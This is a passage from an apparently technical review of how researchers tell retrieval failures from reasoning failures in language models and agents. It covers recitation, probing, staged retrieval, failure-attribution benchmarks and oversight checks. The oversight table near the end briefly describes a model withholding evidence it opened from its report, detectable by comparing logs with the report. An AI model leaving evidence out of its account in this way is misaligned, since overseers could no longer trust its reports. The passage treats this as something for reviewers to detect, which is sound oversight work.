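A more serious objection is that the models recited and solved the problems in separate runs, and only the recitation prompt directed them to the evidence. The MMLU solving prompt also asked only for the number of the correct option, so Llama could not restate the evidence or work through it in writing. The recitation prompt did include an instruction to answer after reciting. Those answers could have shown how often a model fails right after reciting the evidence perfectly, but the published results for these runs include only the recitation scores. The experiment therefore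 shows that Llama could retrieve the evidence from a long prompt, and makes an inference failure likely, but it doesn't show that Llama retrieved the evidence each time it answered wrongly.

The blanks hurt the commercial models in the study less. With 30,000 tokens of blanks, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the maths problems and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on the maths problems. Du and colleagues did not test recitation on these models, which sometimes refused to recite from long prompts.

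### Answering from a fresh copy

The same study tested a simple remedy, *recite-then-answer*. The model first copies the relevant evidence out of the long prompt, then receives a new, short prompt containing only this copy and the question. On the maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a set of questions about multiple documents.

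Mistral could both find the evidence it needed and reason from it, since its second prompt contained only evidence it had recited itself. It did much worse when it had to do both in one long prompt. Reciting the evidence first could fix a failure to find it or a failure to reason from it, so the improvement doesn't show which had occurred. Shortening the prompt can't be the only benefit, since recite-then-answer also raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. The method depends on accurate copying, because a model that leaves out a needed passage in the first step can't recover it in the second.

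*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that read one paragraph at a time. The agent keeps notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs, while a program stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. When the agent stops reading, the program discards the notes and the agent's proposed answer. The same model then answers the question using only the stored sentences.

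One question asked for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. Two older kinds of agent found that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister. One checked and revised each step, made 66 calls to the model, and named an unrelated woman. The other started over after each failure and named Humphrey's mother in all five attempts. In a demonstration run, Diehl and Lim's agent also settled on a wrong candidate while reading, but a fresh call to the model correctly named Mary.

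The wrong candidate looks like an inference failure, since the same model reached the right answer from the same sentences. But while reading, this agent sees only the latest paragraph and its own notes. It may not have written a fact down, in which case the evidence was no longer in its context.

Across three sets of multi-hop questions and two models, the system's F1 scores were 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than those of a plain agent that answered directly. Not all of this gain came from the fresh call, because the system's notes also guided its choice of paragraphs, and it could read six of them, while the plain agent had to read and answer within six turns.

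### Quoting and answering in the same response

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) avoided the problem of separate runs by having GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote the evidence in a document and classify the document in a single response. They then compared the quotations with evidence marked by human annotators, using 300 items sampled from each of five datasets.

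*Recall* is the share of the gold evidence that the model quoted, and *precision* is the share of its quotations that matched the gold evidence. The table gives both for GPT-4, first for its right answers and then for its wrong ones. The last column shows its accuracy when it had to find the evidence itself and when the researchers supplied the gold evidence alongside the document. (The last two rows come from GPT-4 Turbo, which could handle the longer documents.)

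| Dataset | Recall, right → wrong answers | Precision, right → wrong answers | Accuracy, own → gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.84 → 0.63 | 86.1% → 88.7% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.12 | 83.3% → 94.7% |
| WikiAttack (abusive comments) | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.18 | 74.3% → 81.3% |
| Evidence Inference (treatment comparisons) | 0.62 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 0.48 | 88.8% → 90.7% |
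| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.44 → 0.36 | 78.3% → 94.7% |

On SciFact and WikiAttack, GPT-4's recall of gold evidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, but most of what it quoted with its wrong answers was not gold evidence. Elbakian and Carton conclude that errors were more often associated with picking up misleading passages than with missing the key ones. On Evidence Inference, recall nearly halved for wrong answers, so missed evidence probably played a larger part there.

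The precision figures are weaker evidence than they look. In WikiAttack, the annotators marked evidence only in comments that contain an attack. If GPT-4 wrongly classifies a harmless comment as an attack and quotes a phrase from it, the phrase lowers precision but not recall, because there is no gold evidence to match or miss. Low precision then mostly reflects the classification error. The same can happen in SciFact with claims that the document doesn't address. Supplying the gold evidence may also have revealed some answers on these two datasets, because its absence suggests a harmless comment or an unaddressed claim.

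Supplying the evidence is more informative in individual cases. One claim was that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. GPT-4 quoted nothing and answered that the document did not address the claim, although according to the document's first sentence, such cells can have markedly different traits. Given only that sentence, GPT-4 correctly answered that it contradicted the claim, so the original error was probably in gathering the evidence rather than interpreting it.

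### Longer prompts and shorter reasoning

The models Du and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones also reason differently when irrelevant text surrounds a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models, all of which reason at length before answering, on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, both alone and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

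| Model | Accuracy, alone → after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone → after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |

The problem came last in the prompt, so it was easy to find. Rodionov and colleagues also read the reasoning that three models, including the older Qwen3-32B, produced on easier maths problems. They found no sign that the models had misunderstood the task. The models wrote that the Shakespeare was irrelevant and moved on.

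Most of the reasoning the model skipped was checking. When the Shakespeare text was present, Qwen3-32B used 12.4% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36.1% fewer after that. To test whether the surrounding text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model regenerate them in different contexts. With no added text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it did so 46% of the time, and it wrote "wait" and "but" about half as often. Since the reasoning up to the cut was the same both times, the added text must have made the model more likely to stop checking.

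This is good evidence that inference changed, but the effect on accuracy varies. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens when an unrelated exchange came first, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare material.

Other recent work suggests that prompt length matters less than what the model has to do with the text. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy stayed fairly stable in longer prompts when the evidence was in one place, but fell sharply when it was scattered. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) counts a response as correct only if both the answer and its supporting evidence are right. When a question needed one passage, GPT-5 scored 100% at most lengths and 94% at a million characters.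 Scores fell more when models had to combine several passages. Such questions give a model more passages to miss and more facts to combine, so a fall in accuracy could reflect a failure to find the evidence or a failure to reason from it.

Errors caused by hard reasoning can also be wrongly attributed to prompt length. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on logical proofs. In its first version, the prompt contained only statements that the proof needed, so longer proofs always came with longer prompts. In a regression, length accounted for almost all of the fall in accuracy, with a coefficient of −1.48, compared with −0.15 for proof depth. The researchers then tested proofs of different depths from the same prompt, which removed the link between prompt length and proof depth. The coefficients became −0.54 for length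 and −0.36 for depth, both statistically significant.

### Composition failures

A *composition failure* is a wrong answer from a system that had retrieved the evidence needed for the right one. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Saloot and colleagues, 2026) counts these failures in eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions, each requiring one to four linked facts. The models answered in three conditions: with no documents, with all the gold passages at once, and with *staged retrieval*. In staged retrieval, which the paper calls iterative RAG, the model searches up to five times and updates a partial answer as it goes.

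One question described organophosphorus compounds and asked which class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) helps control how catalysts perform alongside them. The system retrieved a sentence that named both these compounds and the right answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes. The model misread the question and answered "phosphine ligands", which belong to the organophosphorus group the question had already described.

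An AI judge labelled a wrong answer a composition failure if the right answer appeared in the retrieved text but the model chose something else, answered too vaguely, or merged several candidates. On average, 87.3% of a model's wrong answers with staged retrieval met this definition. The denominator contains only wrong answers, so the figure does not mean that models misuse retrieved evidence nearly nine times out of ten. GPT-4o, for example, had 193 composition failures among 214 wrong answers, which is about 16% of all 1,186 questions. (Astaraki and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to questions that a model could not answer without documents, but 214 matches GPT-4o's wrong answers on the whole set.)

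If a question needs three linked facts, a search can return the right answer but miss one of the links. Astaraki and colleagues therefore made a second count that excluded any run in which the search had missed a step. The remaining composition failures made up 58.6% of wrong answers on average. This percentage again appears to be out of all wrong answers, including those where the search was incomplete. If so, in nearly 29% of wrong answers, the system had retrieved the answer but not every fact leading to it, and some of those are better described as evidence-gathering failures.

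Even the 58.6% may include cases where the model no longer had the evidence. A step counted as covered if any passage from any search mentioned its main entity or relationship, even if the passage didn't state the needed fact. The system also kept at most two passages from each earlier search, so it could retrieve the right passage and drop it from the prompt before the model answered. The judge also labeled answers strictly. In one case, the model answered "actinide chemistry" where the recorded answer was "uranium chemistry". Uranium is an actinide, so the answer was too broad, but this was not a major reasoning failure.

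Missing evidence also reduced accuracy. On questions that the models could not answer without documents, they were right 77.9% of the time when the search had covered every step and 49.2% when it had not. Composition failures made up most of the errors partly because the searches usually succeeded.

### How staged retrieval beat gold evidence

All eleven models did better with staged retrieval, averaging 80.9%, than with the gold passages, averaging 69.1%. The gain ranged from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 for GPT-4o. This seems odd, because the questions were written from the gold passages, which came without irrelevant documents. The passages were also short, at about 750 tokens for a four-step question, so prompt length is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

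Most of GPT-4o's gain came from being able to reason before answering. It wrote 10 tokens on average when given the gold passages, little more than the answer itself, and about 449 with staged retrieval, including its partial answers. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the gold passages again and told them to reason step by step.

| Model | No documents | Gold passages | Gold passages, step by step | Staged retrieval |
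|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.29% | 56.32% | 78.08% | 81.96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.52% | 68.13% | 81.45% | 84.49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 39.80% | 73.27% | 83.22% | 86.09% |

Step-by-step reasoning closed 21.8 points of GPT-4o's 25.6-point gap between the gold passages and staged retrieval. Staged retrieval kept an advantage of 3 to 4 points, which Astaraki and colleagues attribute to alternating between searching and reasoning. At each stage, the model works on a small part of the problem and chooses its next search from what it has just concluded. The standard version of Claude wrote more with the gold passages than with staged retrieval (910 tokens against 715) and still scored lower, so extra writing can't explain the remaining advantage for that model.

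But the models also read different text in the two conditions. Each search returned ten passages from the whole collection, and some may have supplied useful background or explained a fact more clearly than the gold passage did. Giving a model all those passages at once would show how much the staging itself helped, but the study has no such condition.

As in Xia's synthetic test, gold evidence did not set an upper limit. The gold-evidence score also depends on the prompt, and asking only for a short answer can make a model look much worse at inference than it is. GPT-4o failed 43.7% of the questions when given the gold passages, but only 21.9% when it could also write out its steps, so about half of the apparent inference failures disappeared with the same evidence.

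The choice of prompt also affects Xia's ratio, which divides the gain from retrieved evidence by the gain from gold evidence. For GPT-4o with staged retrieval, the ratio is 49.67 / 24.03 = 2.07. Taking the denominator from the step-by-step condition instead gives a ratio of 49.67 / 45.79 = 1.08.

Staged retrieval scored higher on average than the gold passages, but it didn't solve every question that the gold passages did. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only with staged retrieval and about 11% only with the gold passages.

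### Information that a model holds but does not report

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look there for evidence that the answer doesn't reveal. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reused two tests from the *Lost in the Middle* study: finding an identifier's partner among 100 pairs, and answering a question from 30 documents. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict which pair or document held the answer, using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

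On the identifiers, at least one layer's probe was almost perfect, even when the model gave the wrong value or reported that it could not find one. On the documents, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers, wherever the answer document was placed. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". They also found that the model was less likely to answer correctly when the best probe came from a later layer. One possible reason is that fewer layers remained to use the information.

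These probes recover only the position of the evidence, so they show less than the slogan suggests. A model could know that document 14 is relevant without having taken in what it states. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and using it in an answer are distinct abilities.

A probe can also read information that the model never uses. Suppose a model's final internal state consisted of two numbers, and its output depended only on the first. The second could record the right answer. A probe trained on examples labelled with the right answer would find it, but changing that number would not affect the output.

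Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, express this with *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If V is the correct value, H is the model's internal state and Y is the value it chooses, then

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H)

The model computes its chosen value Y from its internal state H, so Y can't carry more information about the correct value V than H does, and it can carry much less. The ratio I(V; Y) / I(V; H) is the share of H's information about V that reaches the output.

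Karim and colleagues tested language models with prompts that assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, then ask for KEY1. Filler text separates the assignments from the question, and in the main tests it repeats the wrong word twelve times. At a distance of 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B chose the right word 25.5% of the time from about 50 candidates. They then took the cases where the model had output a wrong candidate and trained a probe on its final layer. The probe recovered the right word in 73.9% of these errors, compared with about 2% for guessing.

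Here the probe recovers the value itself, so in at least some of these errors the model had evidently taken up the evidence. Those errors fit the definition of an inference failure because the model had the right word and reported a different one. At 512 tokens, however, the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a harder version, where the prompt gives the same key several values and asks for the first, it fell from 35.4% to 12.4%. When the probe fails, the model may have lost the value or hold it in a form the probe can't read. Errors that look the same in the output could therefore be inference failures at short distances and locating failures at longer ones.

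Changing a model's internal state gives better evidence of what information the model uses than reading that state does. Karim and colleagues copied parts of the internal state from a successful run into a failing one. Late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feed-forward blocks tended to push the model towards the wrong one. This suggests the model can lose a correct value in the last stages of computing its output.

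Karim and colleagues also tried restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400, so the model could report the word when a copy was nearby. But the restatements also made the right word appear more often relative to the twelve wrong ones, so distance may not have been the only obstacle. They designed controls with sham and incorrect restatements but report results only for correct ones. Most of their tests used artificial tasks and models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the same mechanism causes errors on real documents.

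Models make similar mistakes on larger tasks. In a test from *RecaLLM* (2026), a model solves a maths problem whose answer identifies the key for a value it must look up in the prompt. Models still solved the maths correctly, but they reported the value much less accurately than when they could look it up without the maths step. Even when the researchers inserted the correct key and the exact words that precede the value, models often went on to write a value that wasn't in the prompt. The models had the right key, but the test doesn't show whether they failed to take in the value or took it in and miscopied it.

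In one run from *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose contexts grow as they work, the agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46 while handling the same data. A better search would not have prevented the error, because the agent had already found the right number.

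## Errors with more than one cause

The agent that misrecorded the vibration reading made one mistake, and the cause was clear because the right number was already in its context. Many wrong answers involve two mistakes, so the share of errors attributed to evidence-gathering depends partly on how researchers count these cases.

### Two repairs and fifty points

Suppose a system answers 40% of questions correctly, 50% with better evidence alone, 50% with better reasoning alone, and 90% with both. How much of the combined 50-point gain is credited to evidence depends only on the order of the repairs. Evidence adds 10 points if an engineer improves it first, and 40 if the engineer improves reasoning first.

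The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders. If v is the system's accuracy after the repairs in brackets, the share for evidence is

½ × [v(evidence) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(reasoning)] = ½ × 10 + ½ × 40 = 25

Reasoning also gets 25 points. Each repair alone gains 10, and combining the two adds another 30, which the average splits equally between them.

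The Shapley value of 25 points divides the credit fairly between the two repairs, but it doesn't predict how much either one alone will raise accuracy. An engineer who makes only one repair will gain 10 points. In a second system, either repair alone might raise accuracy from 40% to 80%, and both together to 90%. The Shapley values are again 25 points each, although either repair alone now gives 40 of the 50 points gained by making both.

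The figure of 25 also does not mean that a quarter of the questions failed for lack of evidence. Of 100 questions put to the first system, 10 might need only better evidence, 10 only better reasoning, and 30 both. Alternatively, either improvement alone might be enough for 10 questions, while 40 need both. The four accuracies would be the same in both cases, so only the results for individual questions can distinguish them.

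### One failed run, two repairs

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested repairs on 62 failed runs by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Another model read each run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they repeated the agent's own action at that step and let the agent continue five times. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the repair.

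In one run, the agent failed because its email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 diagnosing models replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the control. Two other models went back nine steps and made the agent look up a particular order, which led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none for the control. The first repair corrects what the agent wrote, while the second gives it information to read. Since both repairs can work, success alone doesn't show which problem was *the* cause.

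Across the diagnoses, making the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 percentage points, and redoing the faulty operation raised it by 46.5. The two kinds of repair came from different mixes of runs, so these figures don't show which kind of failure is more common. A repair can also work by doing the agent's job. The diagnosing model may have worked out the right amount itself before writing the email.

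The control matters because agents often recover by chance. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

### How a labelling rule picks the cause

Most studies give each wrong answer a single label, so they need a rule for cases where several labels fit. Wei and colleagues, who compared search agents with and without a running list of sub-questions, go through four labels in order and stop at the first that applies:

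1. *Scoring dispute*: the output contains the recorded answer, but the judge marked it wrong.
2. *Gave up*: the agent wrote that it could not find the answer.
3. *Reasoning error*: the search returned every gold passage, or the agent marked a sub-question as settled while evidence was still missing.
4. *Missing evidence*: the search never returned some gold passage, and no earlier label applies.

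Only the agent with the list can meet the second condition for a reasoning error, because the other agent doesn't record when it considers a sub-question settled. Suppose both agents decide that Nell published The North Star, and neither finds Douglass's biography. The agent without a list gets the label "missing evidence", but the agent with one gets "reasoning error" for the same mistake because it has marked the publisher as settled. If either had written that it couldn't find the wife's name, the label would be "gave up", even though the same passage is missing in all three cases.

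Reasoning errors rose from 52 to 138 after the researchers added the list. As Wei and colleagues note, this doesn't show that reasoning got worse, because the list exposes premature decisions that the other agent may also have made without leaving a record.

Their breakdown by question length shows the effect of the rule even more clearly. Without the list, reasoning errors made up 15.0% of failures on questions linking two facts but only 1.7% on those linking four. The drop is probably due to the rule rather than to better reasoning over longer chains. Without the list, a failure counts as a reasoning error only if the agent has retrieved every gold passage, and a search is less likely to return all the passages when there are four than when there are two. With the list, which adds the second way for a failure to count as a reasoning error, the share on four-fact questions was 21.2%.

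### The 95 and the 15

*FinRCA-Bench*, a benchmark for financial AI systems, evaluates a system's evidence and its answer separately. In each synthetic case, the system must determine whether anything is wrong and, if so, why a company's invoices, payments and bank records don't match. Because the benchmark's software planted the faults, the evaluators know which records each diagnosis needs. They sorted 437 cases as follows. The total also includes nine cases lost to technical failures.

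| Evidence retrieved | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 64 | 15 |
| Incomplete | 254 | 95 |

The paper concludes that the design of the retriever, not the ability of the model, accounts for most of the system's performance. Retrieval clearly mattered, since the same model diagnosed 2.05% of cases correctly with a retriever that looks for similar text and 72.44% with one that follows recorded links between transactions. But the comparison tests only one of the two repairs in the worked example. It used a single language model, so it doesn't measure how much a better reasoner would have improved the results.

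Three of the 15 kinds of fault also account for 69 of the 95 retrieval failures: conflicting changes to a supplier's details, bank transactions missing from the company's books, and payments matched to the wrong bank transaction. The model diagnosed none of the 71 cases of these kinds correctly. The retriever's design restricted access to suppliers' histories, ruled out guessed links between payments and bank transactions, and had no way to search for missing records.

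Without those three kinds of fault, the count is 26 to 15 instead of 95 to 15, and the comparison of error rates reverses. The model was wrong in 26 of 280 cases with incomplete evidence (9%) and in 15 of 79 with sufficient evidence (19%). Missing records presumably didn't help the model, and the cases with sufficient evidence may have been harder. But the reversal is another reason not to attribute all 95 errors to retrieval.

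The definition of sufficient evidence also affects the count. The retriever returned every required record in 159 cases, but only 80 met a stricter standard that also covers conditions such as the absence of an expected record. The 79 cases in the top row of the table were evidently counted under the stricter standard. Requiring only the records would roughly double the number of sufficient cases, and any wrong answers among the added cases would count as reasoning failures instead of retrieval failures.

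### Why studies disagree about the main cause

Published shares of errors look comparable but often measure different things.

| Study | What it counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, agent without list | Some gold passage never retrieved | 66–69% | Wrong answers |
| Wang and colleagues, BrowseComp | No gold page in any search result | 43–47% | All questions |
| Astaraki and colleagues | Right answer retrieved but not given | 87% | Wrong answers |
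| *FinRCA-Bench* | Incomplete evidence and wrong label | 86% | Wrong labels |
| *FinRCA-Bench* | Incomplete evidence and wrong label | 22% | All cases |

The last two rows describe the same 95 errors. The first and third rows can both be correct, though they seem to contradict each other, because an agent can retrieve a passage containing the right answer without retrieving every gold passage. The same wrong answer could therefore count as a retrieval problem in one study and a reasoning problem in the other.

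The strength of the retriever can determine how many errors count as reasoning failures. *FinRCA-Bench* counts a wrong answer as a reasoning failure only when the retrieved evidence is complete. The text-similarity retriever did not find complete evidence for any case, so no error could count as a reasoning failure, however badly the model reasoned. If the retriever were perfect, every wrong answer would count as a reasoning failure.

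Harder searches also increase the share of failures that involve missing evidence. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, exploration failures made up about 78% of failures on BrowseComp and 6% on GAIA. For Wei and colleagues' agent without a list, the share of failures with missing evidence rose from 62% on questions linking two facts to 81% on those linking four. Researchers who tested the same agent mostly on short questions would therefore attribute a smaller share of its failures to missing evidence.

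Models can sometimes reach an answer without all the gold evidence, as the 254 correct diagnoses from incomplete records suggest. Xia notes that annotators may also leave out alternative names or repeated supporting evidence. If another passage contains the same fact, a missing gold passage may not have contributed to the error.

Some error rates are shares of claims or actions rather than of answers. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked individual claims and actions in research agents' runs. Actions built on earlier false claims made up less than 2% of actions in every system they could measure. Even so, one such action can ruin a whole report. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run.

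Leaving out errors that are hard to label also changes the share of errors attributed to each cause. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) first labelled 2,225 failures, 56.5% of the total. A model judge later proposed labels for 1,351 of the remaining 1,714, and it labelled 790 of these as failures of factual knowledge on one version of HotpotQA. The first count had included almost no HotpotQA failures. The paper warns that percentages from the labelled failures do not describe all failures.

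### Who decides what went wrong

Labels from human experts are uncertain too. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems. They call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and choose the earliest when several qualify. They assume that the later steps also go right after the correction, so an early mistake can count as decisive even if the agent would have made another fatal one afterwards.

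Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, not by correcting the runs and restarting them. The work took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether the information was unavailable or the agent had failed to retrieve it. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

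MAST, a taxonomy published by Cemri and colleagues in the same year, sorts the failures of such systems by type. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) concludes from this line of work that a failure may become visible at a different step from the one that did most to cause it. Annotators may also differ in which step they are looking for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels the earliest step at which a run went off course in a way that led to the failure. This may not be the step whose correction would have saved the run.

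Annotators find it harder to agree on what caused an error when runs are long. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 students labeled failed runs that averaged 156 steps. On runs with more than one annotator, pairs agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, and the best automated method matched the final step labels 24.1% of the time. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed more closely, scoring 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

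Models also disagree with each other about which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each name the step responsible for 1,496 failures. All three chose the same step for 766 of them, and people reviewed the 384 that had no majority. In Canale and Soulis's study, pairs of models chose the same step 62% of the time. When asked twice about the same runs, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer only 74% of the time.

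High agreement can also be misleading. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected labels that someone else had prepared, and agreed on 97.4% of one set. But each accepted nearly 97% of the labels, so they would have agreed about 93.6% of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936) ≈ 0.59

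Annotators can also agree because they share a convention. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step matched 67–96% of the labels in the data they tested. They then replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents, looking for an action that made success impossible, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible, and the label marked the point where it stopped. On the 66 confirmed cases, naming the last step did little better than chance.

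These studies mostly measure agreement about where a run went wrong. Two people can agree on the step and still disagree about whether the agent lacked evidence or misread it. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) had this problem with runs where either a reasoning error or an uninformative search result could be blamed, and they discussed each one until they agreed. Discussion helps if the instructions were unclear. But *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out that sometimes the data don't contain enough information to determine the label, and in those cases annotators who reach a consensus are still guessing.

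Allowing several causes reduces the pressure to guess. In *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of AI systems for security testing, annotators could give each failed run several causes, and they reached an average kappa of 0.71. *SIRCA* (2026), an automated method, also returns a set of causes, but it needs an extra stage to narrow the set to one step because some benchmarks accept only one.

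### Tests for one wrong answer

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about why an agent failed needs an experiment in which the researcher restores the run at a saved point, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets it continue. They also want researchers to measure how faithfully the restored run reproduces the original. The same approach works for a single wrong answer if the researcher has the saved prompt and access to the same model.

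1. **Check the scoring.** If the answer is an acceptable alternative, or the recorded answer is wrong, there is no model error to explain.
2. **Run the same prompt again several times.** If the model is often right, the original error was partly chance, and later tests have to compare success rates instead of single answers.
3. **Check whether the context was sufficient.** If it wasn't, the model lacked evidence, but this alone doesn't show that the lack caused the error.
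4. **If evidence was missing, add it.** As a control, add an irrelevant passage of the same length in other runs. If the missing evidence raises the success rate clearly more than the control does, its absence was a cause. If the model still fails, something else is wrong as well, or the added passage was not the one it needed. Trying other queries with the same retriever can then show that the passage was reachable, but not that it wasn't.
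5. **If the evidence was already there, remove everything else.** If the model now succeeds, the surrounding text interfered, but the model may have either missed the evidence or misused it. If it still fails, an inference failure is likely, unless the evidence is harder to interpret than it looked.
6. **Look for signs that the model took up the evidence in the failed run.** If it stated the needed facts correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion, this is an inference failure. If it didn't state them, remove the passage and measure the probability of the right answer. A clear fall suggests that the model used the passage but gave it too little weight. No change means that the model ignored the passage or had the same information elsewhere, and asking the question without documents may show which.
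7. **Repair the reasoning with the original evidence, then repair both.** The researcher might ask for written steps or point out a faulty inference. The hint must not supply a missing fact, because telling the agent that Douglass published The North Star would repair the evidence as well.

Steps 4, 5 and 7 provide the worked example's four conditions for a single question. One is the original answer, which was wrong. The table shows how to interpret the other three, where "right" means reliably right over repeated runs.

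| Evidence repaired | Reasoning repaired | Both repaired | What the results show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Repairing the evidence is enough |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Repairing the reasoning is enough |
| Right | Right | Right | Either repair is enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model needs both repairs |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Undetermined |

These results show what would fix the answer, which does not always identify what went wrong. In the North Star case, giving the agent Douglass's biography would probably have been enough. Asking it to check whether Nell was the publisher might also have worked, since that could have led it to search for Douglass. The definitions used here classify this error as an evidence-gathering failure, a label that does not reflect the second fix.

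"Undetermined" is the right verdict when the saved prompt is gone, when repeated runs don't show a difference between a repair and its control, or when no test can distinguish an ignored passage from a duplicated one. Researchers can set the threshold for a verdict before they see the results. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) continues each run from an agent's error and from just before it. It calls the error recoverable if at least 50% of the continuations from the error succeed, and avoidable if at most 25% succeed from the error but at least 50% succeed from before it. It calls all other cases ambiguous.

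Undetermined errors should stay in the total. If 40 of 100 errors are evidence-gathering failures, 20 are inference failures and 40 are undetermined, then evidence-gathering failures account for between 40% and 80% of all errors. Dropping the undetermined errors would give a single figure of 67%, which the tests don't support.

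## What each kind of error means for oversight

The ordered tests for a single wrong answer need repeated runs and the saved prompt. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer usually has only the answer and the passages it cites.

A reviewer who has the report and the passages it cites can check whether each passage supports its statement and whether the conclusion follows. In the North Star case, a careful reviewer who read the biography of Nell might notice that Nell was not the publisher. Omissions are much harder to see. If a report on a drug cites six trials in which the drug worked, nothing in those trials shows whether it failed in a seventh. To find the seventh trial, the reviewer needs the search log, an independent search, or prior knowledge of the field.

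The table matches the main kinds of error to the checks that can and can't reveal them.

| Kind of error | Trace it leaves | Check that can catch it | Check that misses it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search never returned the evidence | No matching result in the search log | Independent search with other queries or another search engine | Reading the cited passages | Better queries, a better retriever or a larger collection |
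| The agent saw the result but didn't open it | A result in the log with no page opened | Comparing the results with the pages opened | Reading the cited passages | Better page selection |
| The model missed a passage in its prompt | A passage in the saved prompt that the answer ignores | Asking again with only that passage | Confirming that the search returned it | A shorter prompt, or reciting the evidence first |
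| The model drew the wrong conclusion | A claim that the cited passage doesn't support | Checking each claim against its source | Another search for the same passages | Written reasoning, or a fresh call with only the evidence |
| Stored knowledge outweighed the passage | An answer that contradicts the prompt | Comparing the answer with the passage | A judge that holds the same belief | Clearer instructions about which source to use |
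| The model withheld evidence | A page opened in the log but absent from the report | Comparing the log with the report | Reading the report and its citations | Requiring a full list of results, with reasons for leaving any out |

### A reviewer faced with 100 errors

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 70 are omissions and 30 are bad inferences from evidence it cites. A reviewer who reads the answers and citations catches 80% of the bad inferences and 5% of the omissions:

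0.80 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 24 + 3.5 = 27.5
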